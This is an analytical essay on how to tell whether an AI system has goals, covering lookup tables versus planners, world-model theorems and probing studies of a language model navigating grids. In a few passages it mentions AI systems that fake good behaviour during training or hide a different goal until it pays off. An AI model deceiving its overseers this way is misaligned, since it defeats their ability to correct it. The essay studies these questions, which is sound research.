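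Different assumptions rule out different pairs of planner and reward. If the observer assumes that the planner does no worse than chance at getting reward, this rules out the reversed pairs. It doesn't rule out the reflex, because when the reward is always zero, acting at random earns no more. The observer can rule out the reflex by assuming that the planner is sensitive to the reward, so that the robot would have behaved differently under a different reward. The greedy planner with Shah's recipe satisfies both assumptions. To exclude it, the observer can require the reward to depend on where the robot ends up and not on which move it makes, as Wentworth and Lorell do. Under all three assumptions, the robot prefers the dock.

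Assuming too much also causes errors. Revealed preference theory assumes that people choose rationally, which is often an acceptable approximation, but it implies that anyone who fails to reach an achievable goal wanted to fail. A model that allows for random mistakes avoids this conclusion, but a mistake that someone makes repeatedly still counts as evidence of a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few assumptions about the planner and the reward will be enough, with data supplying the rest. They mention an early attempt at this, in which a flexible model of the planner starts out noisily rational and then adapts to the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent.

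With a machine, an engineer can replace some of the assumptions with inspection. Armstrong and Mindermann treat a planner purely as a mapping from rewards to policies, so in their formalism a reflex and a search that produce the same moves differ only in how they would respond to other rewards. If an engineer opens the robot and finds a search routine with the dock's position as its target, they can change the target and see whether the robot goes somewhere else. If it does, the reflex account of that robot is false. The engineer still has to decide whether the number the routine works with is a reward or a cost, normally by checking which way the robot goes.

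## A lookup table and a planner that behave alike

An engineer who opens a robot and finds a search routine aimed at a charging dock learns something that the robot's moves alone didn't show. To see how much, imagine two robots that always make the same moves but work differently inside. Both have to reach a charging dock on a 10 by 10 grid of open and walled cells. The walls differ from maze to maze, but the dock is always in row 9, column 9. At every step, each robot receives a map of the walls and its own position.

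The planning robot stores the dock's row and column in memory. It labels the dock's cell 0, the open cells next to it 1, the unlabelled open cells next to those 2, and so on until it reaches its own cell. It then steps to a neighbouring cell with a lower label. If several qualify, it takes the first in the order up, right, down, left. If there is no route, it stays where it is.

The table robot looks up each move instead of searching for it. Its table has a row for every combination of map and position, and each row contains one move. An engineer filled in the table by running the planning robot's program on every combination and writing down the result, so the two robots make the same moves in every maze.

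If a preference is an observer's summary of behaviour, both robots prefer the dock. Both take another route if somebody blocks a corridor, so the summary doesn't fail as it did for the robot that shot at blue things. If a preference has to be a state inside the system, only the planning robot is a candidate, because nothing in the table robot's memory represents the dock.

### Shimi's argument from prediction

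Adam Shimi, an AI safety researcher, argued that two systems that behave the same way in every environment must be equally goal-directed, even if one contains a big lookup table and the other a little person. People ask whether an AI is goal-directed to predict other things about it, mainly whether it will be safe and whether it will perform well enough to compete with other systems. Both depend only on what the AI does. If two systems with identical behaviour could differ in goal-directedness, he thought, goal-directedness would no longer be linked to the things it is supposed to predict.

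Shimi thought people should use a system's source code to work out how it would behave, since the code is usually all they have. But he thought it was a mistake, one he had made himself, to search a neural network or a C program for the place where the goals are and define goal-directedness by what turns up there.

One commenter compared goal-directedness to anger. Knowing that someone is angry helps us predict whether they will throw a punch, but two equally angry people may not be equally dangerous, because one may be tired and go to bed. So a property can help us predict something without corresponding exactly to it. The commenter added that people who only fantasise about punching someone, and people who pretend to be angry, would be difficult cases for a behavioural definition of anger.

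Shimi accepted that his argument probably failed, but he kept its conclusion. If somebody would act the same in every situation whether they were angry or pretending to be, the difference doesn't matter for predicting whether they'll throw a punch.

Another commenter found a gap in the logic, which a simpler case makes clear. Whether a car fits through a gate depends only on its size. We may use the car's make to predict whether it will fit, but that doesn't mean the make depends only on size. The commenter thought that goals cause behaviour, so two systems can behave the same way and still have different goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds the same causal idea at the core of what it calls instrumentalist accounts, and questions the assumptions behind both behavioural and mechanistic approaches.

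The first commenter also doubted that the case of two systems with identical behaviour should matter. In the commenter's view, nobody could build two generally intelligent systems that behaved identically but thought differently, except by using an infinite table. Rejecting a structural concept because of such a case would be like telling a rocket engineer that "length" is no good unless it works at the speed of light. A more realistic comparison is the Go program AlphaGo with and without its search. The full program looks through many possible continuations before it moves, while its value network, which judges positions, plays very well without looking ahead. It would be hard to tell from a few games which was searching, but knowing would help an observer predict their moves in new positions.

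In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi restated his view more modestly. He isn't a behaviourist, and he thinks looking inside a system is probably the only tractable way to check whether it is goal-directed. But first he wants a clear account of the range of behaviours people have in mind when they worry about goal-directed systems. Even someone who prefers a structural definition needs this account, because the structure has to produce those behaviours. A reader asked how this could work if a goal-directed system can imitate any behaviour to deceive. Shimi answered that the system must eventually act towards its goal to achieve it, but he wasn't sure anyone could detect the deception before then.

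*On Goal-Models* criticizes a similar definition of a world model, a system's internal picture of how things are. Some researchers define it as something that generates predictions of observations, which the essay compares to defining a parliament as something that generates laws. That definition of a parliament is technically correct, but it leaves out the disagreement and bargaining that produce the laws. A commenter on the essay made the same point with a distinction that goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege. A function's extension is the complete list of its inputs and outputs, and its intension is closer to the procedure that gets from one to the other. In these terms, the table robot's table is the extension of the planning robot's program.

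The list is enough to find out which laws are in force, but not to predict what will happen when the governing party loses ten seats.

### Block's conversation machine

Ned Block, a philosopher of mind, gave the best-known argument that a system's internal workings matter. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he described a machine that could hold an hour's typed conversation as well as a person could. Its programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three lines and repeats the process.

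Block thought this machine had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and wrote it down. He compared the machine to someone who plays two grandmasters at once, with black against the first and white against the second, and copies each one's moves against the other. This person plays brilliantly without thinking of any of the moves. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he called psychologism.

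Block would still call Martians intelligent if they acted like people but processed information quite differently. He excludes one kind of process, without claiming to know what all the acceptable kinds have in common.

Block's argument is about intelligence. He thought older objections had already refuted behaviourist accounts of desire, including the objection, illustrated by Sam's wasabi, that choices depend on beliefs as well as desires. But the table robot is an obvious counterpart to his machine. The planning robot's program found every move that gets the table robot round a wall, in a search it ran before anyone switched the table robot on. Someone who agrees with Block could say that the table robot only echoes a preference for the dock, much as Cummins said that the chess program executes an instruction whose author held the belief.

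*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, rather than its internal processes, shows that it is unintelligent. If so, the machine isn't a case of intelligent behaviour without intelligence. That reply doesn't apply to the mazes, where the two robots make the same moves by construction.

Another reply is that the machine couldn't exist. Block quotes an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain a hundred such sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, far more than there are particles in the universe. He answers that his target is a claim about the concept of intelligence, so the machine only has to be logically possible. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) argues instead that no memorising machine can pass the Turing test, in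 which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their typed answers.

Both sides are right, because they are answering different questions. Block's machine can show that "intelligent" doesn't mean "gives sensible answers" even though the machine couldn't exist. But an observer of a real machine can safely assume that it isn't Block's.

### Changing the robots

Looking inside the two robots lets us predict what will happen if somebody changes them. An engineer can redirect the planning robot to row 1, column 1 by overwriting the two numbers in its memory that give its destination. The table robot stores no destination, so the engineer would have to find and rewrite every table entry where the new destination requires a different move.

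Damage also affects the two robots differently. The planning robot stores the dock's column number, 9, in binary as 1001. If a fault flips the last digit, the number becomes 8, and the robot will go efficiently to the cell beside the dock. If a fault stops the labelling at 20, the robot will fail in any maze where the dock is more than 20 steps away. An error in one row of the lookup table changes only one move from one cell in one maze. If that row changes from "up" to "down", the table robot may shuttle between two cells forever in that maze, but it will still perform perfectly in all the others.

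Suppose the owner moves the dock to row 1, column 1 and trains both robots by correcting their moves in a thousand mazes. This changes at most 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 rows in the table robot's table. In the next maze, that robot will almost certainly head for the old location, because none of the corrected rows apply. If training can adjust only the planning robot's two stored numbers, a few well-chosen corrections will rule out all but one of the 100 possible destinations, and the robot will then go to the right place in mazes it has never been trained on. If training can alter any part of the program, we can't be as sure of this, because training might add exceptions for the thousand mazes and leave the old destination in memory.

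This is a problem for Shimi's premise as well as his inference. Safety depends only on behaviour, but that includes what a system does after a fault, an update or an attempt to correct it. Two systems that behave identically in every environment may still not be equally safe to retrain. Shimi could reply that what a robot would do if somebody changed its memory is also a fact about its behaviour, so the robots don't behave alike and aren't a counterexample to his view. But nobody would know which changes to ask about without opening the robots, and a list of behaviours that includes the effect of overwriting a particular memory cell is already most of a mechanistic description.

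*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests of this kind, in which an experimenter intervenes on a system to find out whether it only appears to have a goal or contains a mechanism that stores and stabilises information about one.

Such a test can show that a robot stores a goal without showing that it plans. An engineer could build a third robot with a memory that holds the dock's current position and a larger table that has rows for every possible position. Overwriting that memory would redirect this robot just as it redirects the planning robot. The third robot explicitly represents where to go, because the stored position stands for a cell and the lookup uses it that way, but it does no planning. The robots would still respond differently to damage.

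### Why nobody could build the table

A hundred cells that can each be open or walled have 2¹⁰⁰ possible layouts, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. With 100 positions for the robot and 100 for the dock, the table needs about 1.3 × 10³⁴ rows. Leaving out the cases where the robot or the dock would be inside a wall removes roughly three quarters of them, but about 3 × 10³³ remain. If each row of the full table took a single carbon atom, the table would weigh about 250,000 tonnes, while the planning robot's program would fit on a page.

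So a machine of ordinary size that takes a shortest route through any of these mazes can't be using a table. It must exploit some regularity in the mazes, but it can do so without a goal or a search. Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* gives the example of mazes without loops. A robot that always follows the left-hand wall will reach the end of any such maze without a map or a destination. The rule fails in more varied mazes, such as an open room with a dock in the middle, where the robot would keep following the outer wall and never reach the dock.

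In 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He used "agent-like architecture" to mean roughly a model of the world, a goal, and a search for an output that leads to the goal according to the model. He admitted that the terms were vague. The answer is trivially yes if we define agent-like behaviour as whatever only such an architecture can produce.

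Garrabrant didn't think a giant lookup table was a direct counterexample. Perhaps the only way to find a table that acts like an agent is to use an agent-like process. His longer version of the conjecture therefore allows the architecture to be in the program, in its causal history, or in whatever process brought the program to our attention. The table robot fits the second, because a planner filled in its table. Evolution may play the planner's role for the Sphex wasp, which is known for repeating a fixed routine whenever it meets the same stimulus. Garrabrant wanted his definition to include evolution.

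That makes the conjecture more plausible but less useful for finding out what is inside a particular machine. A thermostat also has intelligent designers in its history, but that is no reason to think it plans.

*Agent structure problem*, a short account by the research group Dovetail, explains why the answer matters to people who worry about dangerous AI. If the conjecture is mostly true, they could put a lower limit on how agent-like a system's internal structure is by measuring only its performance. If it is false, there could be systems that perform reliably in many environments without having the structure of an agent, and these might be safer.

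Altair and a team of six tried to make the conjecture precise in early 2024. They hypothesised that an agent has a world model, a planning module that uses the model to predict the outcomes of possible actions, and a representation of its values that selects among those outcomes. They imagined running every possible policy in every environment of some class and discarding those that perform badly. This would not remove lookup tables, since any policy that does well has a table that does equally well. The team therefore proposed also discarding policies with long descriptions, because a table needs a row for every sequence of observations. With ten possible observations at each step, there are 10²⁰ sequences of twenty steps. Another way to remove tables is to keep enlarging the class of environments until the tables have too few rows to cover it.

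They hoped to show that the policies left after this filtering become more agent-like as the runs get longer, the required performance gets higher and the permitted length gets shorter. The permitted length can't shrink indefinitely, because a ten-line program has limited abilities. Altair says they didn't have a theorem or even a conjecture, because they hadn't defined most of the objects involved, including the degree of agent structure. He would find a disproof as exciting as a proof.

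The third part of the hypothesis, the representation of values, is the one that matters for preferences, and the one we can learn least about from performance. Researchers in this field measure how well a system optimises by using an ordering of world states from worse to better. As *Values* points out, the system need not represent that ordering internally, so it may exist only in the notes of the person measuring.

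*Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* has since proved something more limited. It models policies as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states that change according to their input. For every finite environment, some finite table performs arbitrarily close to the best possible, so high performance alone implies nothing about structure. But the post finds an upper limit on how robust a class of unstructured policies can be as the environment grows, and shows that the automata of all policies above this limit must share a certain structural feature, though this is much less than a stored goal.

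### What the world-model theorem proves

The most substantial result concerns world models. Researchers use the term loosely for anything from video generators to learned simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use it for an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, which are the chances that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

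The paper assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can see the whole state and can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of each action's results don't change. The agent receives a goal as input and chooses its actions by a fixed rule. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one place and then another, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. Goals can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can succeed either by repairing a machine or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault.

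The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. The theorem then says that somebody who knows only how the agent acts on each goal can work out every transition probability with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof estimates probabilities from the agent's choices between the alternatives. Suppose a robot on a slippery floor manages to move right in 70 per cent of attempts, and an observer wants to discover this figure. The observer gives it the goal of trying ten times and either succeeding at most six times or succeeding more than six times. The robot must commit to one alternative by its first action. The chance of more than six successes is about 65 per cent, so a good agent commits to that. If the threshold is seven, the chance of exceeding it is only 38 per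 cent, so the agent commits to the other alternative. The observer can infer from this switch that the chance of moving right is around 0.7. Longer goals allow more precise estimates. For P = 0.7 and an optimal agent, the error is at most 0.20 at depth 11 and 0.065 at depth 101. If the agent is only half as likely to succeed as it could be, the maximum error at depth 101 rises to 0.092.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

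If an agent only pursues goals about the next state, no procedure can recover anything about the transition probabilities from its policy, even an optimal one. An agent needs a model of those probabilities when it has to combine several steps.

This is a much stronger result than the theorems that let an observer describe a system *as if* it maximised utility, since that description can fit even a robot that twitches at random. The method of Richens and colleagues estimates the environment's real probabilities, so its estimates could be wrong. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the method to agents that see only part of the state, and shows that less general agents already contain enough information to compute a model of the environment.

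But the word "contain" in the title is easily misread. The proof uses only the agent's policy, not its architecture, so it holds for a table as much as for a planner. Suppose a table robot is made for a single maze, with a row for each combination of position and destination and no map. An observer can test whether a cell is walled by picking open cells on either side of it and looking up the robot's move from one to the other. The cell is open if the robot moves straight ahead and walled if it sets off round the cell. Repeating this can recover much of the maze from the table, though no part of the robot represents the maze or uses a map to choose a move. The map is in the table in the way that Cummins's address was in his directions. Richens and colleagues say that they prove a model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it for planning.

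The theorem shows even less about represented goals. Richens and colleagues describe three related problems. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Their method derives a world model from a policy and a goal, and the observer already knows the goal because the observer supplied it. An agent that meets the theorem's conditions must respond to the goal it receives, as a satellite navigation system responds to the address somebody types in, but the theorem doesn't show whether the agent has a goal of its own or how it stores the one it was given. The planning robot with its dock permanently in row 9, column 9 falls outside the theorem because it can't take the other goals that the proof requires.

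### Clean and messy goals

A trained network has far too few weights to hold 10³⁴ rows, and the theorem suggests that one able to pursue long and varied goals will have learned a good deal about its environment. But it still needn't work like the planning robot internally. Joe Carlsmith's report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training distinguishes between clean and messy goal-directedness. A clean system, such as the planning robot, has a "goal slot" and a separate "goal-pursuing engine", which includes the world model and the ability to reason about means and ends. In a messy system, behaviour that looks goal-directed comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, each triggered by particular circumstances, and it is hard to say which parts are goals and which are beliefs or skills.

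Carlsmith connects messiness with being "sphex-ish", a term taken from the Sphex wasp. The more sphex-ish a system is, the sooner its behaviour stops looking like the pursuit of a goal when circumstances change. He regards this as a matter of degree and suspects that humans are somewhere in the middle. A person can reason through an unfamiliar task, often doing a decent job at the first attempt, but may also take a cookie from a jar while walking past without deciding to.

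Varied tasks favour explicit reasoning, while the need for speed in a narrow range of tasks favours rules of thumb. A bond trader with well-trained instincts will often beat one who reasons about every trade, though those instincts may fail with cryptocurrency. Because every real system has limited resources and experience, Carlsmith expects even rather advanced AI to remain somewhat messy.

The difference affects what training can do. In a clean system, a small adjustment to the slot would direct all of the system's abilities towards a new goal, as with the planning robot's two numbers. In a messy one, training might have to change many heuristics, tastes and habits of attention at once. Carlsmith gives the example of two equally capable men who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob is an animal-rights advocate who wants to give his wages to animal charities, and Fred simply loves doing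 the work efficiently. Fred will probably do it better, because Bob's compassion affects how he handles the animals as well as what he wants the money for. Nobody could remove that compassion without changing the rest of Bob.

For a messy system, "it prefers the dock" can be a good summary of behaviour without corresponding to anything an engineer could overwrite. It would then help predict what the system does in new mazes, as far as its heuristics still apply, but not what happens when somebody tries to give it a different goal. Carlsmith thinks it is a very open question how clean neural networks' cognition will turn out to be. He also warns that a model that looks goal-directed in training may not behave in any coherent direction outside it, in which case asking which goal it has would be the wrong way to predict its behaviour.

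## A language model walking to a target square

The planning robot stores its goal as two numbers, and nobody has found a similar goal slot in a language model. But researchers can record the numbers a model computes as it works and test what information they contain. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with a model that had to walk to a marked square, a task nearly the same as the planning robot's.

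The model was GPT-OSS-20B, whose weights OpenAI released publicly in 2025. It received each grid as text, with # for a wall, an underscore for open floor, A for the agent's position and G for the goal. Its instructions were to get from A to G in as few steps as possible. At each step, it chose to move up, down, left or right.

### How well the model walks

The researchers used grids of five sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and six wall densities, from open floor to mazes without loops. They generated ten grids for each combination and had the model attempt each grid ten times, for 3,000 attempts in total. They found the shortest routes with a search algorithm and counted a move as optimal if it lay on one of them.

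The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3 per cent on the smallest grids to 78.7 per cent on the largest. It was 100 per cent on open floor and 66.6 per cent in the mazes without loops, partly because a random move is less likely to be optimal in those mazes. On open floor, two of the four moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so an agent moving at random would be right about half the time. In a maze without loops, only one move does, so it would be right a quarter of the time.

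A model that tended to head for one corner could also score well if the goal was usually there, just as the CoinRun agent scored well by running right. To check for this, the researchers reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance.

They then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of attempts, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Another set of grids had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model collected this key 67.3 per cent of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of these attempts, compared with 75.5 per cent on matching grids without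 a key.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions don't fully suppress this association. The prompt may also contribute, because it explains how keys and doors work and stresses that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door. Cutting that passage when there is no door would help to tell the two explanations apart. Under either explanation, "it is trying to reach G" predicts most of what the model does, and its behaviour around keys is a quirk, like the chess program's tendency to bring its queen out early.

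### How a probe works

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (the unit of text that the model processes). In GPT-OSS-20B, the list has 2,880 numbers. A probe is a separate, simple model that researchers train to estimate a quantity from this list. To estimate the distance to the goal, for example, they run the language model on many grids, save the activations and the true distances, and adjust the probe's weights until its estimates are close to the true distances. Then they test the probe on new grids.

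A linear probe can only multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. If this is enough to recover the distance, the activations already held it in a simple form that later layers of the language model could use just as easily. A non-linear probe is a small neural network, so it can do calculations of its own. Suppose one activation is positive when the agent is in the top half of the grid, and another is positive when the goal is. A non-linear probe could learn to report whether the two are in the same half, even if the language model never worked that out. No weighted sum of the two activations would give the answer. A powerful enough probe that received the whole grid could find the shortest route by itself, so its success would not be evidence that the language model had found it.

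Researchers therefore need to know how well the probe would do without anything the language model has learned. They can train the probe on shuffled labels to see how much it can memorise, or on the activations of a network with random weights. Those activations still contain traces of the network's input, so a probe might find the letter G there too.

### The decoded map

Arghal and colleagues took activations from the last few tokens before the model began to reason, which mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's reply. They trained the probe to identify what was in a cell from these activations and the cell's row and column. They then applied it to every cell to produce what they call a cognitive map.

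The non-linear probe named about 70 per cent of cells correctly, and 75.7 per cent on 11 by 11 grids. The linear probe's accuracy on those larger grids was 39.1 per cent in the paper and 31.6 per cent in a poster by Arghal and colleagues. Arghal and colleagues report no control with shuffled labels or an untrained network. The coordinates alone would also account for some of the accuracy. If a wall surrounds every grid, as in the prompt's example, 24 of the 49 cells in a 7 by 7 grid are walls that a probe could name without any activations.

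The researchers suggest that the model encodes the grid non-linearly, but the linear probe's poor performance is weak evidence for this. The probe adds one term for the activations to another for the cell's row and column. Moving one cell to the right therefore changes the probe's score for "goal" by the same amount on every grid, although the change should depend on which side the goal is. A fairer test would have a linear probe estimate the goal's row and column directly. When the researchers trained both kinds of probe to estimate the distance to the goal, which doesn't require picking out a cell, the linear probe was off by 3.4 steps on average and the non-linear one by 3.2.

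The results for the agent and the goal are more informative than the overall accuracy. Depending on the size of the grid, the non-linear probe correctly labelled the goal's cell 83 to 99 per cent of the time and the agent's cell about 70 to 100 per cent of the time. But it also gave these labels to many nearby cells. On 15 by 15 grids, it labelled about twelve cells per grid "goal", and only 7 per cent of the cells with that label were the goal. The probe's training encouraged this, because the researchers repeated examples of rare classes until they were as common as the rest. The cell with the highest probability for each label was on average less than two steps from the right place, even on the largest grids, so the activations seem to carry the approximate positions of both the agent and the goal.

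### Mistakes that fit the map

Arghal and colleagues used the decoded maps to try to explain the model's mistakes. Suppose the goal is to the right of the agent, but the decoded map puts it straight above. Moving up is then the best move on the decoded map, even though it is a mistake on the real grid. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. The figure ranged from 37.4 per cent in the mazes without loops to 88.4 per cent on grids with few walls. They conclude that many of the failures come from an inaccurate internal picture of the grid, rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

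If the model acts on the decoded map, though, we would expect the map to predict its moves better than the real grid does. It predicts them slightly worse. Averaged over the grid sizes, 82.5 per cent of moves were optimal on the decoded map and 86.9 per cent on the real grid. The published rates imply that about 13 in every 100 moves on the 15 by 15 grids were optimal only on the decoded map, and about 13 only on the real grid. On the 7 by 7 grids, about 1 in every 100 was optimal only on the decoded map, and about 9 only on the real grid.

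The researchers' explanation is that choosing one cell for the agent and one for the goal discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed the three, five or ten most likely cells for each, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did. But allowing ten possible goals makes more moves count as optimal whether or not the model uses the map. A useful control would randomly shift the agent and goal from their true positions by as much as the probe's errors. If these maps accounted for just as many moves, the errors in the decoded map would not be specific evidence of what the model had got wrong.

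### Planned steps, and the effect of reasoning

The researchers also trained a decoder to read the model's next ten moves from its activations. The decoder had to predict all ten at once so it couldn't build a route from its own earlier guesses. Using activations from after the model had reasoned, the best version got the first move right 66.5 per cent of the time. With activations from before the reasoning, it got the first five moves all right in 7.3 per cent of cases and the first seven in 3.8 per cent. Random guessing would get one move right 25 per cent of the time and five in a row 0.1 per cent of the time. Larger decoders didn't consistently do better, which suggests the decoder wasn't simply solving the grid itself.

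Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because routes often contain straight stretches. If the model repeated its previous move 70 per cent of the time, somebody who picked a direction at random and guessed it five times would be right in 0.25 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 6 per cent of cases. The model also chooses each later move separately, when it receives a later version of the grid. Activations that carried only the rough direction of the goal would help predict those moves, even if the model had chosen only the next one.

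Reasoning made the map harder to read. The probe's overall accuracy fell from 75 to 60 per cent, and the share of goal cells it recognised fell from 83 to 56 per cent. The decoder got better at predicting the next move but worse at predicting long sequences, and the non-linear probe's average error in estimating the distance to the goal fell from 3.2 steps to 2.7. Arghal and colleagues think that reasoning shifts the model's representations from the layout of the grid towards the choice of the next action. The map may also remain available elsewhere, since the grid is still in the prompt and the model can draw on those tokens when it writes its move. The last tokens before the answer therefore don't have to hold a copy.

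### A place on the map and a place to reach

The study supports the claim that the model represents where the target square is, to within a cell or two, though the missing controls limit that support. It doesn't establish that the model represents the square as somewhere to go, or that either representation affects its moves. A model could represent the location without representing it as a goal, and it could represent both without using either to choose its moves.

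The probe's "goal" label refers to the letter G. A model that had to count the walls in the same grid might represent the position of the G just as well. The researchers found that the probe recognised walls less reliably than the agent and the goal. This may be because the model kept mainly what the task required, or because A and G are easier to track, since each occurs once in a grid that may have dozens of walls. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* gives another reason for caution. It describes a GPT-2 model (a small, older language model) that learned only to predict the steps of random walks on grids. The model developed a robust map-like representation of space, although its task involved no destination.

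Researchers could test whether the model represents a destination by putting two letters on every grid and varying the instructions. They would train a probe to identify the destination on grids where either letter may be the destination, then test it with new letters and with instructions to keep away from one letter or to count the walls. If the probe tracked the destination across these changes, and found none when the model was counting walls, it would be detecting something closer to "the place to reach" than to a particular letter.

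Researchers have to change a representation to find out whether it causes moves. Arghal and colleagues took pairs of 7 by 7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and required different moves. They used activation patching, copying activations from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other. Copying activations from a single layer never changed the move in 456 runs, some of which targeted the tokens where the probes had found the map.

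Copying every layer at once changed the move only when done at the grid's tokens or at the token just before the answer. The first is close to giving the model the other grid, and the second is close to giving it the other answer, so neither isolates the representation that the probe read.

The model may still use the map despite the negative result, because it may hold the same information in several layers, and changing one layer would then not be enough. A more informative experiment would change only the goal's location, wherever the model holds it, and test whether the model then walks to the new square, going around any walls in the way. Steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations, is one way to attempt this.

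### Xu and Rivera's classifier

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, had earlier tried to detect goal-directedness without looking for any particular goal. Their definition compares two ways of generating a policy. The first picks every action at random. The second draws a random reward function and finds a policy that is close to optimal for it. A policy's goal-directedness is its probability under the second method divided by its probability under the first. If a classifier trained on equal numbers of both gives a policy a 90 per cent chance of having come from a reward function, its score is 0.9/0.1 = 9. Another version gives higher scores to policies that suit sparse reward functions, which give reward in only a few situations, because earning such rewards should take more foresight.

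Sampling language models in this way isn't practical, so Xu and Rivera instead trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on maths problems. Some copies learned from every token in a text, and others from only one random token per text. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart by their activations. On copies trained on a different set of maths problems, the classifier correctly ordered them by sparsity, from one token to ten tokens to all tokens.

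The classifier can therefore recognise sparse training. Calling it a detector of goal-directedness assumes that sparse training makes a model more goal-directed, as the people who labelled the examples did. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* similarly objects that people who use this method pick examples of systems they consider goal-directed and hope the classifier will generalise from them, but without exact criteria they have little to check its results against.

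The assumption is also doubtful here. Averaged over many random choices, the error on one token is about the same as the error on all of them. Both kinds of training therefore push the model towards the same predictions, but the sparse kind has a noisier signal. The classifier may have learned to detect the effects of that noise.

Xu and Rivera acknowledge that they have no ground truth for goal-directedness, and that their classifier may be detecting the fine-tuning process itself. Their classifiers for a simple taxi game also failed a test. Xu and Rivera altered 70 to 80 actions in each trained policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops, but the classifiers rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals.

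*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* goes further and argues that networks don't encode goals directly, because very different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. In its experiment, up to 1,000 small networks were each trained on one of two classification tasks, and probes failed to identify from the raw weights which task a network had learned. This is weak evidence against probing activations, since a probe can fail on a network's raw weights even when its activations are easy to interpret. The argument about different arrangements is also weaker against the grid-world study, which trained and tested its probes on a single model.

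*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* also gives a more relevant example, a mouse that is looking for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. Even a perfect reading of the mouse's internal states might not show that it is looking for cheese, because that depends partly on what the yellow things around it are. In the grid-world study, the probe's labels are factual, since anyone can check where the G is. But the researchers use their own judgement when they treat a representation of the letter as part of an objective.

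### Whether watching the model is enough

Arghal and colleagues conclude that behavioural evaluation alone isn't enough to characterise how agents represent and pursue their objectives. The claim about representation is hardly in doubt, since the planning robot and the table robot make the same moves and only one of them represents the dock. The researchers give two main reasons for the claim about pursuit. An agent may fail because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, and an agent with a different goal may behave well for as long as that serves its purposes.

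When the researchers hid parts of the grid until the agent came near, GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls and returned to known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, also backtracked needlessly. The researchers couldn't tell whether this behaviour came from poor navigation or weak pursuit of the goal, so they used only grids that the model could see in full.

Behavioural tests can sometimes separate the two. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) use subtasks to estimate what a model can do, then measure how far it uses those capabilities towards its goal. In the grid world, researchers could ask the model for the row and column of the G before it moves. If it gave the wrong cell and then walked towards that cell, this would be evidence of a mistaken belief, obtained without a probe. However, asking might also make the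 model more careful.

Behaviour is less informative when an agent has a different goal that hasn't yet affected what it does. Bellot and colleagues showed that even unlimited observation of an agent in one environment can be insufficient to predict what it will do in another. Internal evidence could narrow the possibilities if researchers knew which states control the agent's choices, but the patching experiments haven't identified any. So far, most of what we know about GPT-OSS-20B's objective in these grids comes from its moves. Rotating the grids and swapping the start with the goal ruled out a fixed habit of moving in particular directions, and the tests with useless keys revealed a bias that probing hadn't found. The real grid also predicts the model's next move better than the map decoded from its activations does.

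## Language models choosing between tasks

In the grid experiments, the prompt told GPT-OSS-20B to reach the goal square, so any preference it had for that square came from its instructions. Other researchers ask a model which of two options it would prefer, repeat this for hundreds or thousands of pairs, and fit a ranking to the answers. Some describe the ranking as what the model values. Whether they are right depends on what the ranking predicts beyond the answers used to fit it.

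### From choices to scores

A common way to fit such a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each option a score and assumes that the chance of choosing one option over another depends only on the gap between their scores. Researchers often use the Elo scale, which chess players know from their ratings. If one option is d points above another, the probability of choosing it is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

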